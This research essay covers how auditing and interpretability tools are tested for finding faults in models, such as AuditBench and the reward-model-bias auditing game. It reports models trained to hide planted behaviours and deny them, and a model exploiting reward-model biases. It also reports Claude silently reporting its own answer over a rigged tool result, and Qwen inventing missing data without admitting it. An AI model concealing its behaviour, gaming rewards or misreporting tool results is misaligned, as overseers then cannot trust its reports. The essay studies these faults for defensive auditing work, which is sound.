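Two hundred people then judged classifiers of dog breeds, and only some of them knew what kind of fault to expect. None of the three kinds of explanation led the uninformed group to clearly reject the faulty models. Only one kind led the informed group to do so, a method that tests for a concept the user has named. Heat maps also tended to highlight the tag in networks that ignored it, so someone who suspected the tag could easily conclude, wrongly, that a sound model relied on it.

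Casper, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Red Teaming Deep Neural Networks with Feature Synthesis Tools*, turned the idea into a benchmark by planting 12 triggers in an image classifier. For example, a smiley patch anywhere in a picture made the classifier label it "bullfrog", and a fork often made it choose "cicada". A heat map can reveal a trigger only if someone already has a picture that contains it. Even with such pictures, most of the 16 heat-map methods tested struggled to beat a program that only marks edges. Seven methods that generate pictures to provoke the wrong label did better without needing pictures that contained the trigger, although Casper and colleagues still saw much room for improvement.

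### AuditBench

AuditBench applies the same method to language models. Sheshadri and colleagues made 56 versions of Llama 3.3 70B, each with one of 14 hidden behaviours. The behaviours include flattering the user, subtly favouring Russia's interests when discussing policy, and giving Anthropic's researchers only positive feedback while treating everyone else normally.

Half of the models learned their behaviour from 3,000 conversations that demonstrate it, mixed with 3,000 ordinary ones. The other half learned it from 40,000 invented documents about tests in which the model had shown the behaviour. In their post on the benchmark, Sheshadri and colleagues report that models trained on documents then confessed to the behaviour on about 51% of prompts, and those trained on conversations on 9%. A further round of training taught the models to conceal the behaviour. The milder form gave them good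 answers to imitate, and the stronger form also penalised confessions. Each behaviour therefore has four models, one for each combination of planting method and concealment training.

The researchers tested each model in 50 scenarios designed to bring out its planted behaviour, and every model showed that behaviour more strongly than ordinary Llama did. Mistakes in the data for the stronger concealment training also taught some models to invent the user's next message, so the researchers corrected the data and retrained those models.

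The reader is an agent built on Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model from 2025. It knows that the target has a planted behaviour but not which one. It can always chat with the target, and in twelve of the thirteen settings it also has one other tool. After writing 25,000 tokens it has to make ten guesses, and the run succeeds if a judge decides that any of them captures the planted behaviour. The agent investigates each model 16 times, which makes 896 runs per setting. These are some of the results:

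| What the agent had besides chat | Successful runs |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 35.5% |
| Many varied prompts, with the target continuing a text | 58.0% |
| Many varied prompts, with the target writing a user's message | 53.2% |
| Many varied prompts, with the first words of the answer supplied | 51.6% |
| The same three tools, with the agent writing each prompt | 34.5% to 35.0% |
| Summaries of conversations held by Petri, another auditing agent | 30.9% |
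| Steering towards honesty | 22.3% |

In the three best settings, a second model wrote 20 or 100 prompts at a time and the agent saw all the answers. When the agent had the same kinds of access but wrote the prompts itself, it did no better than with chat alone, so the gain came from the number and variety of the prompts.

The 58.0% is an average over very different models. With the text-continuation tool, the agent succeeded in 86.6% of runs on document-trained models with the milder concealment and 82.6% on those with the stronger one. The overall average therefore implies a success rate of only about 31% on models trained on conversations. The tool may have worked so well on document-trained models because they readily produce more documents like those they learned from, in which case the agent was partly reading the training data.

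Tools that read or alter activations helped only on some models. On document-trained models with the milder concealment, they raised the average success rate from 40.2% to 46.9%, even though this average includes steering towards honesty, which made results worse. They made almost no difference on conversation-trained models with the milder concealment. On both groups with the stronger concealment, the agent did about 4 percentage points worse with them. On conversation-trained models with the stronger concealment, no tool of any kind beat chat by more than 2.1 points, a difference that could easily be chance with 224 runs per setting.

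Feature labels did help with one model, whose planted fault was scepticism about AI regulation. The agent found the fault in 1 of 16 runs with chat alone, and in 8 of 16 when it also saw labels of the model's active features. Several of these labels were about AI governance and regulation, which led the agent to ask about AI policy. On the same model, the agent succeeded in 14 runs with activation oracles and in 15 with each of two tools that used varied prompts. But this was one of the 12 models on which Sheshadri and colleagues had tuned their tools, so these results are probably better than the tools would usually achieve.

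Allowing ten guesses also makes it easier to score well. If an agent never spoke to the target and picked ten faults at random from a list of 50 that included the right one, it would succeed 20% of the time, compared with 2% with one guess. A benchmark should include this random agent as a baseline. It should also count wrong guesses, because an engineer who receives ten diagnoses has to investigate all of them.

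Benign models are useful for the same reason. *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur* (Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues, 2026) reports that a person working with an auditing agent identified three models trained to openly sabotage Anthropic and flagged neither of two benign ones. This is encouraging, but with only two to test, an auditor who wrongly flagged half of all benign models would still clear both a quarter of the time.

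AuditBench also doesn't require the agent to find a cause, so its score covers only the first half of error diagnosis. An agent can succeed by reporting that a model favours Russia without knowing what in its training made it do so.

### The tool-to-agent gap

Because full runs are expensive, Sheshadri and colleagues also tested each tool without the agent. In one test, they collected the tool's output on fixed prompts and had a judge who knew the planted behaviour decide which pieces were strong evidence for it. Some tools produced good evidence in tests like this but didn't help the agent. Sheshadri and colleagues call this the tool-to-agent gap and give three reasons for it.

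Agents often left tools unused or used them badly. In two thirds of the runs that offered the plain text-continuation tool, the agent never tried it. When agents could supply the first words of the target's answer, they often chose words that the target would probably have written anyway.

Agents can also miss useful signals among misleading ones. Models steered towards honesty often admitted to faults they didn't have, and the agent wasted time investigating these faults. Agents that read Petri's summaries questioned the target roughly a third as often as agents with chat alone, and in half of these runs they used their questions to test ideas from the summaries, such as self-preservation. As a result, they identified the models that withhold information to protect animals in 37 of 64 runs, compared with 60 of 64 for chat alone. The summaries did help agents identify models that defer to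 users who are wrong, raising successes from 17 to 41.

The agent may also see the evidence and fail to form the right hypothesis. One model responds to impossible programming tasks with code that merely reproduces the expected test results. Its active features included one for the input and output formats of competitive programming problems, which is a good clue, but agents then asked general questions about puzzles and code. Another model becomes increasingly enthusiastic during a conversation. Petri's summaries described this directly, but agents mistook it for sycophancy.

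A judge who already knows the answer can recognise a clue like the programming feature at once, but the agent has to pick it out from a long, mostly irrelevant list. Testing a tool only with an informed judge will therefore overstate its value, much as heat maps looked better to researchers who knew about the hospital tag.

A benchmark can show where a run failed by recording whether the agent used the tool, whether the output contained strong evidence, and whether the agent then tested the right hypothesis. For example, if the agent never opened the feature labels, we can't judge the labels by its failure. A more capable agent might also use the same tools better, so the test is worth repeating when better models come out.

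### Auditing the chocolate model

Anthropic's chocolate model, trained to exploit supposed biases of reward models, can be used to test whether an auditor can find the cause of a model's odd behaviour. The model first learned of 52 biases from invented documents about an Oxford study, and later training taught it to act on 47 of them. The auditor succeeds by discovering that a single motive, pleasing the reward model, explains all the odd behaviour.

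Three of four human teams found the motive, but people can take this test only once because afterwards they know the answer. *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents* therefore describes tests with AI agents, which can start afresh each time. A single agent succeeded in 13% of runs under realistic conditions and tended to fixate on its early ideas. Pooling the findings of many agents raised the rate to 42%. A benchmark has to fix the number of agents in such comparisons, because just four independent runs with a 13% chance each would include at least one success 43% of the time. The researchers also used the model being audited while developing the agent, so the agent's score may be somewhat too high.

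Feature labels helped these agents when the sparse autoencoder's training texts included the invented documents, but the agents failed when it was trained on other texts. An autoencoder is unlikely to learn a feature for a concept that rarely appears in its training texts. With the invented documents included, it learned a feature for reward-model biases, and an auditor could find the documents by looking up the passages that activated this feature most. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues therefore suggest that the labels may have been just a complicated way to search the training data. This would be a serious limitation, because a real model's faults may come from very rare data or from no particular data.

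Anthropic repeated the audit with an NLA and an autoencoder trained only on general text. The auditor was Claude Sonnet 4.6, chosen because it had no knowledge of the original experiment. Anthropic reports that when the auditor couldn't search the training data, it found the motive in 12% to 15% of runs with an NLA and in less than 3% without one. The autoencoder had features for individual biases, such as chocolate in recipes, but none for the idea that connects them. Some of the NLA's descriptions connected the biases, and a few named the Oxford study.

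How much the NLA helped depended on what else the agent could use. It also helped when the agent could search all of the model's training data, but not when the agent could search only the data from the first stage, which included the invented documents. In that case, agents often searched for "reward model" and found the documents almost immediately. They did worse when they could search all the data, because they expected the fault to come from the later stages and searched those first. The NLA didn't significantly increase the number of odd behaviours that agents found. It mainly helped them link a behaviour they had already noticed to its cause.

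The researchers trained the NLA at a layer where earlier work had located a feature for reward-model biases. Explanations from NLAs trained at a later layer mentioned individual biases but not reward models. An auditor who doesn't know what the fault is can't use such a finding to choose the layer and might have to train several NLAs, which is expensive.

The NLA also began as a copy of the faulty model, so its weights already held what the invented documents had taught. Its verbaliser might therefore mention reward-model biases from its own knowledge, even if the activation contains nothing about them. A tester could check this by giving the verbaliser activations from an ordinary Claude Haiku 3.5 writing the same omelette recipe. If its descriptions still mentioned the biases, such mentions would not be evidence of what the faulty model was thinking when it added the chocolate. They might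 still be useful to an auditor, since they would lead to the right diagnosis.

The new success rates aren't comparable with the earlier 13%, because Fraser-Taliente and colleagues used a different agent and changed the grading rules to give more credit for evidence from the model's internal state. The change is reasonable, since the old rules undervalued such evidence, and the researchers checked the new rules against 22 reports they had graded by hand. But the new rules favour the kind of evidence that an NLA supplies. Grading the same reports under both sets of rules would show how much the change affects the success rates.

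### How closely planted faults resemble natural ones

Planted faults are probably easier to find than many natural ones. Sheshadri and colleagues note that training a model on a single behaviour changes a small and fairly readable part of its internal representations. A fault that develops during ordinary training may be spread more widely.

The training data can also make a planted fault easier to find. When the model that favours Anthropic's researchers had to write a user's message, it often invented a user who worked at Anthropic, because its training conversations included many such users. The agent followed this up and identified the favouritism in 14 of 16 runs. A loan model that learned a bias against young applicants from decades of ordinary bank records would be unlikely to produce such a clue.

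The correct diagnosis of a planted fault is also unusually simple, because someone wrote it down in a sentence before training began, whereas a natural fault may have several causes. The agent knows there is something to find, but an auditor examining a model without a planted fault has to consider that it may have no serious fault.

In other ways, planted faults can be harder to find. All the AuditBench models were trained to conceal their faults, whereas nobody trains an ordinary loan model to deny that it considers age. A tool that fails on the AuditBench models might still work well on a fault that nobody has tried to hide. The benchmark's success rates are therefore neither an upper nor a lower limit on how well the tools could find natural faults.

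Making planted faults more natural usually makes the answer key less certain. The patches that Casper and colleagues planted changed the classifier's answer 92% to 98% of the time. Everyday objects such as forks and doughnuts are more realistic triggers, but they worked only 31% to 43% of the time. A reader who tries a picture of a fork and sees the normal answer may wrongly conclude that forks have no effect.

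*A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* reports a similar problem with a state that varies from prompt to prompt. Qwen3.5-27B was trained to add a section sign (§) to its response whenever it believes it is being evaluated, without mentioning the evaluation in its reasoning. The sign gives a label for each prompt, which the AuditBench models don't have. The model also relies on cues that the original version usually recognises without this training, so the state is more natural than a response to an arbitrary trigger. Ten simple classifiers, 22 scores from a method that translates activations into words, and activation oracles all failed to predict the sign reliably.

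Some of this failure may be due to the label. The sign appeared on 99.7% of questions from one multiple-choice exam but only 5% of harmful requests from a safety benchmark, although both are tests. When the model's instructions said that it was being evaluated, the sign appeared on 94% of the harmful requests. So the sign does depend on the idea of evaluation, but without such instructions it may mostly indicate that the prompt looks like an exam question. If so, a method that correctly detected a broader suspicion of being tested would still get a low score.

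The best precaution is to plant the same fault in several ways and see whether the ranking of the tools changes. In AuditBench it changes a lot. Text continuation with varied prompts beat chat by 46 points on models that were trained on documents and had the milder training in concealment. A benchmark made only of those models would have made error diagnosis look almost solved. Sheshadri and colleagues recommend testing tools on many kinds of model, since nobody knows which kind future faulty models will resemble most. None of their tools meets that standard yet, because none clearly helped with the models that were trained on conversations and had the stronger training in concealment.

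## Finding the cause of errors nobody planted

When a fault arises by itself, nobody has written down the right diagnosis beforehand, so the tester has to establish the cause as well as grade the answer. A diagnosis can make three separate claims, and one can be right while the others are wrong.

| Claim | Example for the loan model | Evidence it needs |
|---|---|---|
| Which inputs fail | It wrongly refuses applicants under 25 | More wrong refusals among new applicants under 25 than among similar older ones |
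| Why they fail | It relies on age, because its training data included few young people who repaid | A changed decision when only the age changes, and a changed model when the data change |
| What repair would work | Add records of young people who repaid | A retrained model that no longer makes the error and makes no new ones |

An engineer who asks why a model refuses a request may want to know what in the input or the model's internal state leads to the refusal, or what in training made the model behave that way. An answer to the first question doesn't necessarily answer the second.

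OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) describes a mostly harmless fault for which researchers made all three claims. After the launch of GPT-5.1 in November 2025, use of the word "goblin" in ChatGPT rose by 175%. By the time of GPT-5.4, OpenAI had found that most mentions came from conversations using the optional "Nerdy" personality. It accounted for 2.5% of responses but 66.7% of goblin mentions, about 78 times as many per response as elsewhere. But a third of the mentions came from conversations without this personality, so the personality couldn't be the whole explanation.

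To find out why, the researchers compared answers to the same task that did and did not mention goblins or gremlins. In 76.2% of the data sets they audited, the reward meant to encourage the Nerdy style tended to be higher for answers that mentioned the creatures. Mentions rose during training by nearly the same proportion with and without the Nerdy prompt, which suggests that the behaviour had spread to answers given without it.

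The repair is the least certain part. OpenAI retired the Nerdy personality in March 2026, removed the reward and filtered the training data. Mentions of goblins then became rarer in GPT-5.4, but only because the personality that produced most of them was gone. GPT-5.5 never had that personality and still mentioned goblins more often, because its training had started before OpenAI found the cause. Removing the reward may well have fixed the problem, but confirming this would require testing a model trained without it, and OpenAI gives no figures for such a model. OpenAI also added an instruction to the prompt of Codex, its coding tool, to reduce these mentions. That instruction could work whatever the cause was, so its success wouldn't support any particular diagnosis.

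Counting words and comparing rewards was enough to find the cause, so nobody needed to read the model's activations. It helped that "goblin" is easy to search for.

### The model that answered in Russian

Early versions of Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes answered in Russian, Arabic or another language when the prompt was entirely in English. Anthropic investigated this before releasing the model. In one case, the model replied in Russian to a distressed user who wrote at three in the morning that they were drinking vodka while their mother slept in the next room.

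The model didn't need the word "vodka" to switch to Russian. When Fraser-Taliente and colleagues replaced "vodka" with "champagne", it still answered in Russian. Signs of Russian also appeared at two words that come before "vodka" in the message. At "next", the activation description tool already described the text as opening with Russian, and a feature for Russia became active. At "sitting", the tool described the message as broken English, "likely translated from Russian". (Anthropic called the tool an activation oracle at the time, but it wrote free-form descriptions and didn't answer questions.)

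The researchers then looked at five transcripts, each with an answer in a different language. In all five, the descriptions mentioned that language long before the model wrote any of it, while mentions of other foreign languages stayed near zero. The model seemed to keep treating the user's real native language as something other than English.

This led to the hypothesis that some of the model's training examples paired a prompt translated into English with an answer left in the original language. A model trained on such pairs would learn to detect signs of the original language and answer in it. The researchers later found training data that matched this description.

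The hypothesis came from the descriptions, and the training data confirmed one part of it, that the faulty pairs existed. Finding them is good evidence for the hypothesis, because it was specific and the search could easily have found nothing. But Fraser-Taliente and colleagues don't report retraining the model without the pairs, so it is likely but not established that the pairs caused the switching.

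The claim about the model's belief is less certain. The model might have been preparing to write in Russian without representing anything about the user, and the descriptions would probably mention Russian early either way. Adding a sentence in which the user says they grew up in Ohio and speak only English could distinguish these possibilities. If the belief contributes to the switching, the model should then switch languages less often.

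It is also unclear how much the NLA contributed to the diagnosis. Karvonen and colleagues described the behaviour to two older Claude models, without mentioning the cause, and asked for five hypotheses. Claude Opus 4.1 named the faulty pairs among its first three guesses in all ten attempts, and Claude Opus 4.5 did so in six of ten. The researchers knew the cause when they wrote the description, which may have made it easier to guess. Still, an auditor could probably have thought of this cause without reading any activations. The NLA's descriptions may have been more useful for deciding which guess to check first.

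### The tool result that Claude ignored

In another test of Claude Opus 4.6, the user asked a simple arithmetic question and told the model to use a tool that runs code. The right answer was 491, but the researchers had rigged the tool to return 492. The model reported 491 as if the tool had returned it and didn't mention the conflict.

Anthropic first found active features related to bugs and deception, and investigated whether the model was misreporting the result on purpose. The NLA's descriptions suggested that the model had worked out 491 while reading the question and later used that answer instead of the tool's. They mentioned deception only after the model had given the wrong report, so Fraser-Taliente and colleagues concluded that the model had noticed the discrepancy but hadn't planned to deceive.

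They checked the mechanism with an attribution graph, which estimates how features influence each other and the output in one transcript. In the graph, a feature for "ends in 91", active while the model read the question, pushed towards 491. It had more influence than a feature for "ends in 92", which was active on the tool's result and pushed towards 492.

No language model writes the graph, so it can't contain the kind of detail an NLA invents. This makes the graph a useful independent check, but it only estimates causal effects. A direct test would use sums too hard for the model to do while reading. The model would then have no answer of its own ready, so it should report the rigged result.

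The mechanism also explains only why Claude gave the number 491. A model that has 491 ready could still write that the tool returned 492 and that this looks wrong, and nothing in the graph explains why Claude didn't. The timing argument is weak too, because the NLA can miss things, as it did in the blackmail test with suspicions that the model had written down.

Anthropic had better evidence in a third case, which it calls answer thrashing. Working on a geometry problem during training, Claude Opus 4.6 kept calculating the right answer, 24, and then writing 48. The training data wrongly gave 48 as the answer, so the model had received a higher reward for writing it. An attribution graph traced the model's answer to a "say 48" feature that was active while it read the problem. Anthropic often saw the same behaviour on other problems with wrong answers in the training data. The researchers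 had suspected this cause before they used the NLA, and its descriptions supported their hypothesis.

### Tests built from a model's own errors

Bazzani and Mossing built three tests to measure how often a method would lead to the right diagnosis, which case studies can't show. The tests use behaviors that Qwen3-8B has without special training.

The first is the test, described earlier, of facts that the model picks up but can't report: a blogger's age group, a book's period or a writer's native language. It uses 901 blog posts, 996 book passages and 849 essays. Bazzani and Mossing removed texts that gave the answer away. To score an NLA, a judge estimates the answer from the NLA's descriptions alone.

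The second test is to determine whether a misleading hint caused a wrong answer. Qwen is given 31 multiple-choice questions. In the first 30, a black square marks the right option, and in the last it marks a wrong one. Qwen answers the last question five times with the square and five times without it. The hint caused the error if Qwen chooses the marked option with the square and the right option without it, but not if it gives the same wrong answer in both cases. Bazzani and Mossing keep only questions where Qwen's answer is consistent in at least four of the five attempts, which leaves 438 cases of each kind, matched for difficulty. A judge then reads the NLA's description of the activation at the last square and estimates the probability that the hint was responsible.

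This tests causal diagnosis, because removing the hint shows whether the error depended on it. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues used a similar set of questions, but theirs asked whether the squares marked right answers, which is a fact about the text. If Qwen gives the same wrong answer without the hint, the label shows only that the hint wasn't necessary. The hint might still have been enough to produce the error in a case where Qwen would otherwise have been right.

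In the third test, Qwen has to look up an identifier, find a citation or check a status, but a tool it needs is broken. Bazzani and Mossing wrote 62 such tasks and kept those in which Qwen reliably invented the missing information without admitting it. A judge scores whether descriptions of activations from the invented part suggest that the information is false. One description, for example, mentioned "mock license records". The judge wrongly flagged about 1% of descriptions from transcripts in which Qwen invented nothing. The test can show that a description identifies invented information, but not why Qwen invented it. Results varied so much between training runs that Bazzani and Mossing didn't use this test to compare versions of the NLA.

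### Why more training didn't always help

They trained their NLAs for 500 rounds. All the scores they tracked over training improved sharply in the first 100. After that, the NLAs kept getting better at rebuilding activations and at revealing secret words, but their scores on hints and on bloggers' ages stayed flat, and their scores on the period of a book fell. Bazzani and Mossing offer three possible reasons:

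- The information may not be in the activations. This could explain the results on age, which even Claude Opus 4.8 found much harder to infer from the text than a book's period or a writer's native language.
- The information may be there but contribute little to rebuilding the activation. An NLA has limited space, so training may replace a remark about a book's period with a quotation that helps the reconstructor more.
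- Reporting the information may improve the reconstruction, but the NLA may not have learned to do it yet. In that case, the score should rise with further training, as it did for secret words.

A simple classifier trained on the same activations could help distinguish these reasons. If the classifier can detect a hint's influence and the NLA can't, the activations contain the information and the NLA is failing to report it. If the classifier fails too, the first reason becomes more likely. In the meantime, anyone who wants an NLA for diagnosis should choose the training round that does best on a diagnostic test, which may not be the round with the best reconstruction.

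### Comparing the tools with the transcript

Bazzani and Mossing support the first reason with a result described earlier, in which Karvonen and colleagues found that tools for reading activations didn't help to predict the effects of prompt edits. The predictors were language models, and those with a tool could call it up to five times. These are the predictors' AUROC scores on 1,294 edits for Gemma 3 27B:

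| What the predictor had | GPT-5.5 | Gemini 3.1 Pro | Claude Opus 4.8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| The transcript alone | 0.819 | 0.793 | 0.814 |
| Transcript and activation oracle | 0.810 | 0.784 | 0.810 |
| Transcript and NLA | 0.812 | 0.654 | 0.808 |
| Transcript and labelled features | 0.809 | 0.746 | 0.812 |

No tool improved any predictor's score, and two of them made Gemini much worse. More tool calls didn't help Claude either.

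The predictors did use what they read, but the NLA made Claude more sceptical that edits would work without making it better at telling which ones did. The NLA changed Claude's answer in 16% of cases where the edit worked and 10% where it didn't, and more than four fifths of these changes were towards "no effect". As a result, Claude's accuracy fell from 73% to 63% on edits that worked and rose from 74% to 81% on those that didn't.

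In one such failure, a user asked what goals streamers set on the video site Twitch but didn't name a channel. Gemma looked up a channel called "xqc", which appeared in the prompt only as the default value for an unrelated tool. When the researchers changed this default, the behaviour disappeared. Claude had leaned slightly towards the right answer after reading the transcript. But the NLA's descriptions were about famous streamers, and xqc is one, so Claude decided that Gemma had thought of the name itself and that the default didn't matter. The descriptions may have been accurate, in that Gemma associated the name with famous streamers, but that wasn't why it chose the name.

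This result is discouraging for causal diagnosis, but the test covered only causes in the prompt, where a predictor could see them. It didn't cover causes in the training data, such as the badly translated pairs, which no transcript contains. Most of the behaviours were simple mistakes or odd choices, and Karvonen and colleagues suggest that a model may represent something like fooling a grader more clearly. The tools had helped in tests with planted faults, where an auditor can often look for a concept that is active but absent from the prompt. The cause of a natural error, however, is often an ordinary part of the prompt.

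Karvonen and colleagues conclude that causal claims from these tools are only suggestive until someone tests them with an intervention. This applies even to claims that don't sound causal. For example, "The model viewed the permissions bypass as legitimate" is reassuring only if the model wouldn't have bypassed the permissions otherwise. They also point out that most published case studies don't report what a reader could conclude from the transcript alone, so readers can't tell how much the tool added.

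### Repair as a test

The strongest evidence for a diagnosis is a repair that works because the diagnosis is right. Research on text classifiers used this idea long before NLAs existed. "Why Should I Trust You?", the 2016 paper that introduced LIME, describes a classifier trained to tell posts about Christianity from posts about atheism. The classifier relied partly on irrelevant words. People without expertise in machine learning looked at LIME's explanations and marked words that the classifier should ignore. After it was retrained without those words, the classifier did better on web pages from outside the original data. Testing on new pages was essential, because the irrelevant words had helped the classifier on the original posts.

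The easiest repair to try on a language model is a change to the prompt. The investigation of Gemma's error about the function randomNum, described earlier, used several such changes to rule out other causes. When the investigator removed all the surrounding code, the error rate was 93%, compared with 87% for the original prompt, so the other code wasn't the cause. Adding a comment that explained the parameters only reduced the error rate to 73%. Renaming just one of the parameters, max or min, reduced it to between 7% and 17%, so the error depended mainly on the two names appearing together. An investigation like this costs about two dollars.

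Renaming the parameters fixes the prompt but doesn't change the model, so Gemma may well make the same mistake with the next function that uses these names. Developers usually have to change the training to remove the fault from the model.

To test whether the faulty pairs cause the language switching, they could train two copies of the model from the same starting point, one on the pairs with their answers translated into English and the other on the unchanged pairs. The second copy is needed because further training can change a model's behaviour whatever the data contain. If only the first copy stops switching languages, the pairs were the cause. If both stop, something else in the training removed the error. If the first copy still switches, but less often, the pairs were probably one of several causes.

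The developers would need to test both copies on enough new prompts. Suppose the model answers 1% of English prompts in another language. Even an unrepaired model would then have a 37% chance (0.99¹⁰⁰) of making no errors on 100 prompts. With 300 prompts, the chance falls to about 5%.

Researchers would also have to check whether the repair caused new errors. Deleting every Russian answer from the training data would probably stop the model from answering English prompts in Russian, but it might also make the model worse at helping people who write in Russian. It would also be a poor test of the diagnosis, because it could work even if the translated prompts had nothing to do with the problem. Changing only the faulty pairs, in which a translated prompt has a Russian answer, would be safer and would test the diagnosis better.

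## One benchmark adapted to all four uses: a worked example

A tester can now put the bank's loan model through all four tests. Suppose the model declines everyone under 25. That is the age explanation, and it is true. The job explanation, which is false, is that the model declines people who have spent less than two years in their job. The model, applications and results are invented, and the effects are much tidier than a real study would find.

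### Prediction

The tester collects 1,000 ordinary applications from people with sound finances, so the model approves everyone aged 25 or over. Most of the young applicants are new in their jobs, and most of the older ones aren't. The tester then builds a balanced sample with 250 people in each group.

| Applicants | Ordinary sample | Balanced sample | Model's decision | Prediction from the job explanation | Prediction from the age explanation |
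|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Under 25, under two years in the job | 450 | 250 | Decline | Decline | Decline |
| 25 or over, two years or more in the job | 450 | 250 | Approve | Approve | Approve |
| Under 25, two years or more in the job | 50 | 250 | Decline | Approve | Decline |
| 25 or over, under two years in the job | 50 | 250 | Approve | Decline | Approve |

In the ordinary sample, a reader predicts 70% of the decisions correctly without an explanation and 90% with the job explanation, a normalised gain of 0.67, the same as before. With the age explanation, the reader predicts all of them correctly, a gain of 1.

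In the balanced sample, the reader's accuracy is 50% with or without the job explanation, so that explanation's gain is 0. The age explanation still has a gain of 1.

The baseline falls because the reader's guesses depended on the same pattern. A reader who guessed from time in the job for half the applicants and tossed a coin for the rest would average 70% on the ordinary sample and 50% on the balanced one. The gain of −0.67 calculated earlier for a balanced sample assumed that the baseline would stay at 70%. The reader therefore has to make a new set of predictions without explanations for every new sample.

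A tester who doesn't know that age is the real reason can list the features that usually correlate with time in the job, such as age, income and renting, and include cases that separate each feature from time in the job. The ordinary sample already has 100 cases that separate age from time in the job, and the job explanation is wrong on all of them. Reporting accuracy by group would have exposed this error without new data.

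The age explanation also tests the reader, much like the handwritten explanations that Mills and colleagues gave GPT-4. If the reader had done badly with this true explanation too, the job explanation's low score might only mean that the reader couldn't apply a rule.

*A Positive Case for Faithfulness* warns that the normalised gain becomes noisy when the baseline is high. With a baseline of 98%, ten more correct predictions in 1,000 would give a normalised gain of 0.5.

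### Faithfulness

The tester takes 200 applicants whom the model declined, all aged 22 with one year in their job. The tester first raises their time in the job to three years, which is still possible at 22, and none of the decisions change. The tester then resets it to one year and raises their age to 30, and all 200 decisions change. For these applicants, the job explanation is false and the age explanation is true.

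A real language model would rarely give such clean results, because it may answer the same question differently when asked again. The tester should also run each application twice without changing anything. If 5% of decisions change anyway, ten changed decisions out of 200 after the tester alters a factor are no evidence that the factor matters.

Arcuschin and colleagues deal with this by counting changes in each direction. Random changes should turn approvals into refusals about as often as the reverse, so only an imbalance is evidence of an influence. They needed large samples because the effects were small. The 3.7-point effect of religion, for example, would produce only about seven more changes in one direction than the other among 200 pairs. They also had a model check whether each edit changed anything besides the intended factor, and this check removed 42% of the factors they had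 planned to test.

The stated reasons can be compared in the same way as the decisions. *Hidden in the Reasons* gave four small models 8,373 real mortgage applications twice, once with data for a minority neighbourhood and once with data for a mostly White one in the same metropolitan area. Llama 3.1 8B declined 54.7% of applications from Hispanic neighbourhoods in New York, but 34.0% of the same applications when the neighbourhood was White. When it declined both versions of an application, it cited collateral for 39.7% of the Hispanic versions and 25.4% of the White ones, although the loan was the same share of the home's value in both.

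A lender might reply that location affects how safe a house is as collateral. The reasons given by a version of Llama adapted for finance are harder to defend. In Georgia, this model cited credit history for 52.6% of refusals in Black neighbourhoods and 45.9% in the matching White ones, although the applications contained no information about credit history.

### Control

The bank now wants the model to stop declining young people with sound finances. The tester writes three instructions, adds each to the model's prompt separately, and tries them on 200 new applicants under 25:

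| Instruction added to the prompt | Young applicants declined |
|---|---|
| None | 100% |
| Treat all applicants fairly | 85% |
| Don't count a short time in the job against anyone | 98% |
| Don't count an applicant's age against them | 20% |

The general request for fairness is a better baseline than no instruction, because it also needs no explanation and works better. The age explanation beats the general request by 65 percentage points. The job explanation seems to help a little compared with no instruction, but it does 13 points worse than the general request.

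The instruction about age also changes 15 of 500 decisions (3%) in a separate sample of other applicants. The tester should look at all 15, because approving someone deep in debt is a different problem from declining someone who should get a loan. The tester should then count how many of the 500 decisions change with the general request, and how many change with no new instruction.

Even the age explanation gives the bank useful but insufficient control to use the model, because the remaining refusal rate of 20% is far outside the 2-point limit suggested earlier.

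Real models respond less predictably to such instructions. In *Hidden in the Reasons*, telling Llama 3.1 8B to ignore the neighbourhood cut the average gap in refusals from 12.0 to 5.6 points. For Qwen2.5 7B, the same instruction raised the gap from 4.1 to 4.6 points, and a general instruction to be fair and unbiased raised it to 6.8. Most of the models weren't trained on the prompt format used, which may have affected how well they followed instructions. Still, a bank that knew the neighbourhood was the true reason and told its model to ignore it could have widened the gap.

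A correct explanation may be more useful to someone who can edit the model's activations. *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability* (Karvonen and Marks, 2025) found that simple requests to avoid bias stopped working when hiring tests included realistic details. Neutralising the directions for race and gender inside the models kept the measured bias below 2.5% in every test. The bank would know which direction to look for from the age explanation, but would look for the wrong one if it relied on the job explanation.

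### Error diagnosis

The tester planted the fault by removing the training records of most of the young borrowers who had repaid their loans. An auditing agent can question the model and search its training data, and has to report what caused the refusals. The report has to identify the missing records, not just say that the model is biased against young people.

The agent finds the cause in 4 of 20 runs without an explanation, 3 of 20 with the job explanation and 15 of 20 with the age explanation. The age explanation doesn't mention the training data, so it can't state the cause directly, but it leads the agent to compare borrowers of different ages. With the job explanation, the agent spends most of its time on borrowers who recently changed jobs.

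The tester also has the agent examine a copy of the model without the fault. If the agent reports missing records there too, its successes on the faulty model are much weaker evidence that it can detect the fault.

### How much 20 runs can show

A success rate based on 20 runs is a rough estimate, and the exact (Clopper–Pearson) 95% interval measures its uncertainty. For 4 successes in 20 runs, the upper end of the interval is the true success rate at which 4 or fewer successes would occur 2.5% of the time, and the lower end is the rate at which 4 or more would occur 2.5% of the time.

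| What the agent had | Successful runs | Exact 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| No explanation | 4 of 20 | 6% to 44% |
| Job explanation | 3 of 20 | 3% to 38% |
| Age explanation | 15 of 20 | 51% to 91% |

The age explanation almost certainly helps. If it made no difference, a gap as large as 15 against 4 would occur about once in 800 experiments, according to Fisher's exact test. But the size of the benefit is very uncertain.

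The results don't show whether the false explanation does any harm, since 3 and 4 differ by a single run. If the true rates were 15% and 20%, the tester would need about 900 runs of each kind to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference.

Many papers instead use the shortcut of adding and subtracting 1.96 standard errors. *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova, 2025) simulated thousands of small evaluations and found that these intervals are usually too narrow. Even with 100 cases, the 95% intervals contained the true rate only 92.5% of the time.

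The shortcut is worst when every case comes out the same way, as in the faithfulness test. With 0 changed decisions out of 200, it gives an interval of zero width, as if the tester had proved that time in the job never matters. The exact interval runs from 0% to 1.8%.

Bowyer and colleagues prefer the Wilson interval to the exact one, which tends to be wider than necessary. Here the Wilson intervals are 8% to 42% without an explanation and 53% to 89% with the age explanation, so the choice of interval makes little difference.

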